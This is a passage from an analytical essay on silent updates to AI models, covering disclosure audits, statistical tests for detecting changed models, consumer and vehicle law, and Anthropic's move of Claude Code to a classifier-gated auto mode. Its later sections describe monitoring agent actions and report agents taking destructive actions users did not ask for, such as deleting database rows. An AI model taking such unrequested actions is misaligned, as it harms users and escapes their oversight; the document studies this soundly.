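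*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) traces a single problem, update opacity, to these three failures. It occurs when people cannot work out why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. The paper's main example is an imagined system that reads stroke patients' brain scans and clinical data and recommends treatment on the spot, transfer to a specialist centre, or monitoring. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Part of what doctors have learned from experience about when to trust the system is now out of date.

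If the provider never compared the old and new recommendations by age, nobody can warn the doctors. If it made the comparison but left the results in a technical file, the warning doesn't reach them. If it sends the whole file to a doctor who has minutes to decide, she won't have time to use it. Emailing the file to more people would solve only the second problem.

Update opacity is about changed answers, so it applies less well to new abilities. ChatGPT had no way to pay for things before it gained a wallet, so there was no earlier version to compare the wallet with. But notice of the wallet can fail in the same three ways.

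### What nine providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of this information is public. Their audit covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) and seven hosts that run models for customers, such as Amazon's Bedrock. They set 29 questions for the nine companies in advance and answered them using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how much two raters would have disagreed.

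The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. A company could miss points for something it had done if outsiders could not find it. For part of the study, for example, Meta's API was open only as a preview or through a waiting list. The individual answers are more informative than the total, partly because the total weights the questions oddly. A long notice period before a model's retirement can earn three points, while a way to match a model to its safety tests earns one.

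| What the auditors looked for | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Changelog entries on how existing models' behaviour changed | 3 or 4 |
| Changelog entries that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model being served to its safety tests | 0 |

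The paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that record behaviour changes to existing models. Either way, it is fewer than half. Most of the changelogs cover launches and prices, so their readers would learn when a new model came out but could easily miss a change to the one they were already using.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why the last row is zero. The company's safety report describes tests of "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Developers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its tests to the model it serves. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that it tested the final released version, although some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders still have to trust that Anthropic's servers run the model in the report.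 *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of 13 developers and hosts, also found none whose public documents connect a safety test to the system users get.

The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the files are identical to the ones she tested.

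Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it by name. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. A university researcher who runs weekly tests has less to fear from such a clause than a rival company does, so the figure of six probably overstates the legal barrier. Still, Anthropic enforced such a clause in July 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns.

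Disclosure may be getting worse. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers' transparency each year, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition also added new questions and companies, which may account for some of the fall.

### How to catch an unannounced change

Outsiders can also test the model itself. An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so testers collect many replies and check whether the overall pattern has changed.

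In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from two sources and measured how closely the texts matched, position by position. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the models probably differ. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test caught a typical alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision, 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 they compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and the test flagged 11 as different. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost of hourly audits would add up.

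Token probabilities make frequent checks much cheaper. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the API returns, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Repeat this, say, ten times.
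2. Collect a second set of readings later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from one reading, use the lowest value in that reading.
4. For each token, take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. The mean of these differences is the test score, S.
5. Shuffle all the readings into two random groups and recalculate S, many times over. If very few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

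Suppose one token's average log probability falls from −0.5 to −0.7, so its probability drops from about 61% to 50%, and another's rises from −2.0 to −1.6, or from about 14% to 20%. With only these two tokens, S is the average size of the two changes, (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.3, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

To measure the error rate, Chauvin and his co-authors made 290 altered copies of five small open models, some changed only slightly. When one comparison used an altered copy and another used the original, S was higher for the altered copy about 92% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Checking one model every hour would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

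The tester still has to decide how large S must be to raise an alarm. If 5% of checks on an unchanged model raise a false alarm, hourly checks will produce about one a day. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a far stricter rule when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for over four months, and so they probably missed small changes. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, but could not confirm them. Two of the providers they asked never replied, and two declined to give details, though one of those said that it makes changes regularly.

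Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they search for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. With the model's randomness setting at zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but a tied prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears.

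An unchanged model that picks two tokens equally often will give the same one three times in a row in 25% of cases, and ten times in a row in 0.2%. Taking more samples reduces false alarms but costs more. Five prompts with three samples each gave nearly the same accuracy as log probabilities, for $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog entry recording that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

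### Something changed, but what?

None of these methods shows whether a system has become more capable or gained authority. One of the 37 changes found with log probabilities, at a host called Chutes, left the probabilities the same but attached them to different tokens. Chauvin and his co-authors suspect a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text, but the same method could also flag a large gain in ability. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the difference in two models' replies and the difference in their scores on a programming test.

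More detailed tests help, but even they can mistake a change in settings for a change in ability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model changed during a study although the researchers had fixed the version. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, but when the researchers later tried to restore the setup, it reasoned first in every trial. The paper concludes that what changes may be "a policy, not a capability". One part of the bias being measured had halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

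The cheap monitors are also poorly suited to detecting slow change. The log-probability monitor compares each day's readings with the previous day's. If a provider moved another 1% of requests to a new model each day, the alarm might never go off, even though the new model would handle every request after 100 days. The monitor's baseline shifts daily, much as a user's idea of normal shifts with each release. Comparing new readings with the first set would fix this, but the tester would still learn only that the model was different.

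Delegated authority is even harder to test this way, because a new payment tool may exist only in the chatbot app. To find it, a tester has to read the release notes and check the app's menus.

Outsiders can reasonably run the cheap test all the time and a large set of tasks whenever it raises an alarm. The large set can reveal changes that matter to users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also points out that this study and the similar ones it reviews don't state the smallest change they could have detected. A finding of "no change" is therefore difficult to interpret.

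### What regulators can see

Regulators have powers that researchers lack and may receive information from companies in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Poor public documentation is therefore weak evidence of what regulators know.

But officials still have to determine whether what companies tell them applies to the system now in use. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an auditor who approves a model before release. If the provider later changes the system but keeps the name, the auditor cannot tell from the name whether her approval still applies. She can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, which wastes effort when nothing has changed, or treat every use as possibly unapproved.

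In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether the fix worked without knowing which versions to compare.

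A code sent with every answer could in principle let outsiders detect an update. OpenAI's older API returns such a code, a "system fingerprint" meant to identify the configuration behind each reply, though the company now marks the feature as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the four dated snapshots, which OpenAI presents as fixed, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

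The code can also change with the servers and software that run the model, so OpenAI did not necessarily alter a snapshot 163 times. The log-probability monitor found no change in one of these snapshots, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", between June and December 2025, yet the same snapshot returned 129 codes in the two months of 2026. The periods differ, so both results can be right. A code that changes this often is useless as a warning, whatever the cause. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest special hardware that would sign each answer with proof of the configuration that produced it, but this needs the provider's cooperation and expensive new infrastructure.

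The three public bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The research on silent updates does not establish which releases they examine, or whether they also examine the updates in between. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of the total change these bodies see. An official who had examined only the launch version of "deepseek-v4-flash" in April would have missed both of the models that DeepSeek later served under that name. Each body could show what it has examined, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing a list of the versions it has tested, with dates.

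### Would more disclosure bury the important changes?

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that disclosing every update would overload users. OpenAI's release notes for 8 June are a small example of the problem, since the new ability to send email appeared below charts and a table of contents.

Their answer is to notify people only when the system has moved far enough from the version originally deployed. A provider chooses measurements that matter for the system's use, records them at deployment as m₀, and records them again after each update as mᵢ. It tells users about the update if

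Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

where Δ is the size of the difference, such as the sum of the gaps between the measurements, and ε is the threshold. Suppose that the stroke system recommended transfer for 20% of elderly patients at deployment, that each update adds two percentage points, and that the threshold is five. The first two updates pass without a notice, and the third, which brings the total to six, triggers one. If the provider compared each version only with the one before, it would never notify anyone.

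The rule addresses small steps that add up, but it depends heavily on what is measured. In the stroke example, overall accuracy barely moved, so a provider that tracked only accuracy would have had nothing to report. The provider also has an interest in setting a high threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley would require the provider to document any decision not to notify, so that reviewers could question that decision later. Because m₀ never changes, once the total change from m₀ passes the threshold, every further update triggers a notice, even one that alters nothing, unless the system moves back within the threshold. Resetting m₀ to the current version whenever users knowingly accept that version would solve this problem.

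The overload objection is strong against messaging every user about every change, but much weaker against recording every change in a public log, which burdens only the people who choose to read it. Ferrario and Hatherley want both a one-line banner on the doctor's screen saying that advice for patients over 75 may differ, with a short comparison behind it, and a full record for auditors. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* likewise calls for standard documentation of all model changes. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to log changes to prompts, filters and tools as well.

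Nobody has yet shown that such banners work. A hospital could test one by showing it to half its doctors after an update, then asking all of them a week later which patients the system now treats differently. Choosing what to measure is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because people use it for so many things. New permissions are easier for a provider to report, because they are yes-or-no changes and need no threshold.

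## What the law requires users to be told about updates

The law doesn't always require providers to announce a new permission, even though announcing one is easy. Suppose a woman subscribes to an email assistant that drafts replies for her to approve and send. The provider then updates the assistant to send routine replies without her approval, and announces the change only in a line of the release notes. The price stays the same, and she can restore the old behaviour in the settings. Lawmakers and software companies have written several rules that could help her, though they wrote most of them for other products.

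### Changing a digital service in the EU

The most relevant European rule is Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The directive covers consumer contracts for digital products, including software that runs online. It protects people who pay money and many who provide personal data instead. Someone who uses the assistant only for work has no rights under it unless her country has extended the rules to businesses.

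A provider may always make the changes needed to keep a service in "conformity", meaning in line with the contract and with what customers can reasonably expect. It may go further only under these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The customer pays nothing extra.
3. The provider informs her of the change clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms her access to the service or her use of it more than slightly, the provider also tells her reasonably far in advance what will change and when. It must do so in a form she can keep, such as an email, and explain that she can leave or, if the provider offers this, keep the old version.

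A user can cancel free of charge within 30 days of a harmful change or the notice of it, whichever is later, unless the provider lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost.

The email update meets the condition on cost. The contract probably allows it too, although the European Union's examples of valid reasons are operational, such as adapting to more users or a new technical environment. It is less clear that the line in the release notes is sufficient notice, because the provider has to inform the customer and she would have to go looking for it. But Article 19 sets no deadline or particular form for announcing a harmless change, so a short message in the app, even after the update, might be enough. The provider has to warn her in advance only if the update harms her.

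### When the provider sees an improvement

The provider will say that the update doesn't harm the user, because the assistant can do everything it did before and now saves her more time. The directive's introductory recitals support the provider by describing modifications as often advantageous to consumers. They also call for harm to be judged objectively, based on the service's purpose and the features that are normal for similar products. If most email assistants start sending messages by themselves, that will become a normal feature and be harder to describe as harm, so the legal standard could shift with the market.

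Her best reply is that checking messages before they go out was one of the main features of the service she bought. That argument is reasonable, and stronger if the provider advertised the approval step. But because she can restore that step for free, winning the argument would not give her a right to cancel. It would only mean that the provider should have told her about the setting in advance. A provider that considers the update an improvement won't send that notice, so the customers who most want the old behaviour may not know they can have it back. Microsoft's subscribers were in a similar position when its emails left out the Classic plan.

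If the assistant later sends something it shouldn't, she may be able to show that the service no longer conforms to the contract. She could then demand a repair, a lower price or, if the fault is serious enough, cancellation, but only after the message has been sent.

Article 19 is also poorly suited to gradual change. It refers to "the modification", which most naturally means that each update is judged separately, so ten updates that each do slight harm could all pass. The conformity rules offer some protection because they compare the service with the contract instead of with last month's version. But if the contract promises only "help with your email", the user has little to compare the assistant with.

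The directive doesn't define "modification", and *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal article, treats the word's meaning as a question to settle. It could be hard to decide, for example, whether retraining a model counts as a modification if its features stay the same. Member states can't close these gaps with stricter rules of their own, because the directive forbids such rules on the matters it covers.

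### Old promises and new terms in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026) summarises the two tests. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission about something important is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

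The FTC first used this law against a changed privacy policy in 2004. Gateway Learning, an education company, had rented out customers' information despite promising not to, and had then, without telling them, rewritten its policy to allow sharing. The order (FTC, 2004) required the company to give up the $4,600 it had earned and barred it from sharing information collected on its website before the policy changed, unless customers opted in.

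In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. In 2020, without notifying the people whose data it already held, the company had changed its policy to allow sharing customers' data with businesses such as supermarket chains and supplement makers. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, the change was unfair even though the company hadn't yet put it into practice. The settlement required the company to pay $75,000 and to get express consent before sharing any health data.

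In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). It warned companies against adopting looser data practices, such as training AI on customers' data, and disclosing them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024)).

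All of this concerns data that companies had already collected. The email assistant may use the same data as before and differ only in what it does with that data. The subscriber would have a good case if the provider had promised to send nothing without her approval. Without such a promise, she could argue that the provider's silence misled her or that the change was unfair. The provider would answer that she could have avoided any injury by changing the setting, and she would reply that she didn't know about it.

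She could also compare her permission to the data customers gave Gateway. She let the assistant send email when she had to click to approve each message, and the provider now uses that permission to send messages she never sees. The comparison seems fair, since in both cases a company uses something a customer gave under one condition for use under another, but it goes further than the leading cases.

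The present FTC seems unlikely to take that step. In May 2026, Freeman and Bowling still cited the 2024 warning, but said the agency had only two of its five commissioners and a Republican leadership that tends to use the unfairness test sparingly. They report that its chair says it has no role as a "general AI regulator" unless Congress grants one. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders have moved away from novel theories. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the FTC has also removed at least three AI-related posts from the previous chair's time.

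The FTC has continued to apply the principle that silence isn't agreement since its leadership changed. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors over the company's sale of drivers' location and driving data. Among other things, the order forbids the company to use interfaces that infer consent from silence. It binds only General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, but a provider that treated a subscriber's failure to object as permission would be doing something similar.

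### Software updates in cars

Vehicle regulators compare an updated car with the one they originally approved, however many small updates came in between. In Europe and many other places, an authority tests an example of a new car and approves the whole type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the UN's (2021) Regulation No. 156 for vehicles with updatable software, the manufacturer must assess whether each update adds or enables any function that was "not present, or enabled, when the vehicle was type approved". It must also consider whether the original test results still cover the car, and whether the update adds or alters functions compared with when the car was registered.

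The manufacturer must keep a record of each update and, if it uses the regulation's software identification numbers, a register of the relevant software before and after each update. The number changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval, and inspectors can read it through a standard port. Abraham and Bucknall could not find this kind of link between a tested version and a product in use at any of nine AI companies. In November 2025, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments to the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises them as an update to the rules on these numbers.

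Drivers receive less information than the authorities do. Before a wireless update, the manufacturer must make available the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take, which functions will be unavailable during it, and any safety instructions. Afterwards, the driver must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. One notice can cover a group of similar updates. The regulation doesn't require the driver to agree to the update. The notice describes only the latest update, and the comparison with the approved car stays in the manufacturer's records. A driver who has skimmed twenty notices may therefore have no better idea of the total change than someone who has skimmed twenty changelog entries.

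If a similar regulation covered the email assistant, the provider would have to disclose the change before Tuesday. It would also have to record that the approved version couldn't send messages by itself.

### How Tesla added autonomy to cars it had sold

In October 2014 Tesla began building cars with a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors that did little at first. A year later it sent the cars a software update that let those with the Autopilot option steer within a lane, change lanes and park under the driver's supervision. Tesla publicised the new abilities, and drivers had to turn on automatic steering and accept a warning before using it. Owners who considered this first large increase in capability and agreed to it therefore did so knowingly.

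The later steps were less conspicuous. In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected owners test its "Full Self-Driving" software on city streets. One function let the car roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with another software update.

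The United States doesn't apply Regulation No. 156. American manufacturers certify their own cars and don't generally need a regulator's approval before adding a function. But they must notify owners by letter when they recall a car over a safety defect. Federal law therefore required Tesla to send owners a letter about removing the rolling stops, but no comparable federal rule had required one when Tesla added them.

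In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a downloadable software update that added warnings and checks on the driver's attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked, and noted that part of it was opt-in and easy for owners to reverse.

A safety recall would help the email subscriber only after the assistant's mistakes had revealed a defect. If the assistant sent her messages competently, there would be no grounds for a recall, even if she would have preferred to read them first.

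### Notices for smaller packages

France and South Korea have rules aimed at products that shrink a little at a time. Since July 2024, French supermarkets larger than 400 square metres have had to display a notice near a packaged product whose quantity has fallen and whose unit price has risen as a result. The notice must show the old and new quantities and the rise in unit price, and it must stay up for two months. The shop has to post the notice even though the manufacturer usually makes the change. An equivalent rule for AI would require a business that sells an assistant to tell its customers when the model's developer changes the model.

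South Korea's rule, in force since August 2024, applies to manufacturers of listed foods and household goods. When they reduce the quantity of a product, they must report it to the Korea Consumer Agency and announce it for at least three months on the package, on their website or in the shop. Reductions of 5% or less are exempt, as are those that leave the unit price unchanged.

Under the 5% exemption, a manufacturer could shrink a 100-gram packet by 5% four times, to 81.5 grams, and each cut would be exempt even though the total reduction was 18.5%. Officials could prevent this by adding the cuts together. The French rule has no such exemption, but its notice covers only the latest cut. If a packet shrank from 500 grams to 450 and later to 405, shoppers would see a notice of a 10% cut each time but would never be told that the total was 19%.

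There is little evidence of the effect of either rule, and the closest research is mixed. Chetty and colleagues' tax labels reduced sales only while the labels were up, so a two-month notice might reduce sales for only two months. In the working paper that Janssen and Kasinger cite, unit-price displays made little difference. A better test would compare French shops just above and just below 400 square metres, before and after July 2024, to see whether sales of shrunken products fell further where the notice was compulsory.

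Neither rule would help the email subscriber, because she pays the same price for a product that does more. Still, the French notice would be easy to adapt: "This assistant used to ask before sending your email. It now sends routine replies without asking."

### Extensions that stop until the user agrees

Browser makers have a stricter rule for extensions, the small programs that people add to a browser to block advertisements or check spelling. When an update to a Chrome extension needs a new permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Firefox keeps running the old version unless the user agrees to the update. Both are company policies rather than laws, and neither ensures that people read the prompts before accepting.

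If the email assistant were a browser extension, the rule might not cover the removal of the approval step at all. The assistant could already send the messages the subscriber approved, so removing that step changes only its own behaviour and needs no new permission from the browser. An extension that had only ever drafted messages might need a new permission to send them, and the subscriber would then hear about it before anything went out.

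### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* mentions a ban on "dark patterns" that push people into purchases, more disclosure by influencers, and easier cancellation of digital contracts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the proposal and may change it.

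Easier cancellation would help the email subscriber leave if she learned that the assistant had started sending mail, but it wouldn't tell her about the change. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

### What sets each rule off

| Trigger | Rule | Does the email update set it off? |
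|---|---|---|
| Harm | Advance notice under Article 19 | Only if losing the approval step counts as more than slight harm |
| Harm or deception | FTC law on unfair and deceptive practices | Probably, if the provider had promised to ask first |
| Price | French and South Korean package rules | No, because the price and quantity are unchanged |
| Safety | American vehicle recalls | No, unless a safety defect appears |
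| Any software update | UN Regulation No. 156 | Yes, if a similar rule covered AI assistants |
| New permission | Browser rules for extensions | Only if the assistant couldn't already send email |

Rules based on harm or safety defects depend on somebody deciding that a change is bad. The provider usually decides first, and it has just released the update because it thinks the change is good. A rule based on permissions avoids that judgement but works only if the software divides permissions finely enough. If "send after approval" and "send without approval" were separate permissions, the browser rule would have stopped the assistant on Tuesday until its owner agreed.

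## When a prompt or a default counts as consent

A rule like Chrome's could have stopped the email assistant until its owner clicked "accept", but her click would mean little if she did not know what she was accepting. Consent has to be informed, specific, free and revocable. Her consent is informed if she knows what the assistant will now do and what could go wrong. It is specific if it covers only this change and not later ones. It is free if she can refuse without giving up something unrelated, such as access to her old emails. It is revocable if she can change her mind later and have the assistant ask her again.

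The user also has to have agreed, by doing something she wouldn't have done if she had objected. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, sets similar conditions for consent to the use of personal data, and its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. For many product changes the law requires only a notice, so a provider can make them without the user's consent and without breaking any rule.

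Providers may infer agreement from a click on a permission prompt, an unchanged default, continued use after a notice, or an administrator's choice on behalf of staff. All four were involved when Anthropic changed how Claude Code gets permission to act.

### Who heard about auto mode and who got a choice

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action unless the user had told it otherwise. In auto mode, a classifier model instead sorts each action as safe or risky. It is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

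Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change on 7 August, a week before it took effect. How the change applied depended on the customer's plan and settings.

| Customer | What Anthropic did | How new sessions start |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team user who had never set a default | Showed a notice in the product | In auto mode |
| User of the same plans who had set a different default | In some cases, asked once whether to switch | As before, unless the user agrees to switch |
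| Team user whose administrator had set a default | Nothing | As before |
| Enterprise, API or cloud-platform customer | Left auto mode as an option, with plans to make it the default later | As before, unless the customer opts in |

Anthropic therefore asked only people who had already changed their settings. A developer who liked approving each action had no reason to change anything, because Claude Code already worked that way. Her settings looked the same as those of someone who had never thought about permissions, so Anthropic gave her a notice instead of asking her.

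Anthropic was also more careful with companies than with individuals. It gave Enterprise administrators time to review auto mode before it became their default. A freelancer on a Pro plan may have needed that time more, because she has no security team to advise her.

The change was considerate in other respects. Users can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation. Users' existing rules about which commands may run without approval still apply, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let Claude run almost any code while it is on. As a result, it checks some users' commands more strictly than their own settings did.

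On 22 October Anthropic announced that, a week later, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed. But the evidence it had published in August covered only Claude Code.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic believes that many users approve individual commands by reflex. The 97% alone doesn't show this, because most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. The contrast with plans is also ambiguous, since users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different approach.

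Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These figures fit the earlier finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically.

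To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

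The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both checks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, so adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little in this test. Auto mode missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910, nearly eight times as many. Auto mode also encourages people to let Claude do more, which gives it more chances to go wrong. By these figures, though, fewer dangerous commands would still get through than with human review alone, unless Claude attempted nearly eight times as many.

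People also became less vigilant. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer guarding her company's customer database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the testers had equally little to lose throughout. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

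Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It looked for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, where the user had not explicitly asked for the harmful action. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. It also doesn't show how common such harm is in ordinary, unflagged sessions.

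In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) prefers auto mode to constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it has largely protected the agent against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. He is putting his own effort into running agents where they can't reach the data or tools that would let them do serious harm.

### Whether habit makes a prompt worthless

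The argument for replacing the prompts is that a reflexive click isn't consent, so the prompts obtained little consent and removing them loses little. If the classifier also stops more dangerous commands than people do, users are better off.

This is more persuasive for dangerous commands than for commands that are harmless but unwanted. Users reject 3% of prompts, or three a day for someone who sees 100, and some of those refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. The user may just want Claude to edit a different file. A classifier that looks mainly for harm will let many of these actions through, and the user will have to find and undo them afterwards.

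A more basic objection is that a safe change isn't necessarily one users agreed to. Approving a command is different from agreeing not to be asked about commands. A patient who signs hospital forms without reading them hasn't agreed that the hospital may stop asking for consent. Likewise, a developer might click through most prompts and still want to keep them, perhaps because she reads the ones that mention the live database, or because the pauses help her follow what Claude is doing.

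Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about some commands, and Anthropic could cite this as evidence of what users wanted. But people who wanted fewer prompts could already get them. The other 38% had apparently done neither, and we can infer little about their preferences from what the rest chose.

Providers make many safety improvements without asking anyone, and nobody expects a company to get each customer's permission before it fixes a security hole. The same reasoning would cover auto mode if it only made the agent less likely to do damage. But Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude working for hours, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review. Safety can justify a new check on Claude's actions without justifying longer unsupervised work. Longer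 unsupervised work delegates more authority to Claude, and a user might reasonably want to make that decision herself.

Anthropic could easily have asked her, because it had already written a one-time question for people who had set their own default and could have shown it to everybody. Some would have clicked "yes" without thinking, but answering one question about how the tool should work is closer to approving a plan than to approving the hundredth command of the day. Users reject plans often enough to suggest that many of them think before approving one.

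Willison's approach suggests it would be more useful still to ask users which folders, accounts and sums of money an agent may use, and then let it work freely within those limits. Few people can judge whether a line of code is dangerous, but most can decide whether they want software to have access to their bank account. This agreement would be more specific than "use auto mode", and the user would not need to renew it every few seconds.

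### What an unchanged default shows

Most users who stay in auto mode may do so because it is the default, not because they prefer it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants, most of which compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If half of all users would choose auto mode when they had to switch it on, an effect of that size would leave about three-quarters of them in it when it was the default. A third of the users in auto mode would then be there only because it was the default.

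The size of the effect varied widely, and in two of the studies the default backfired. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

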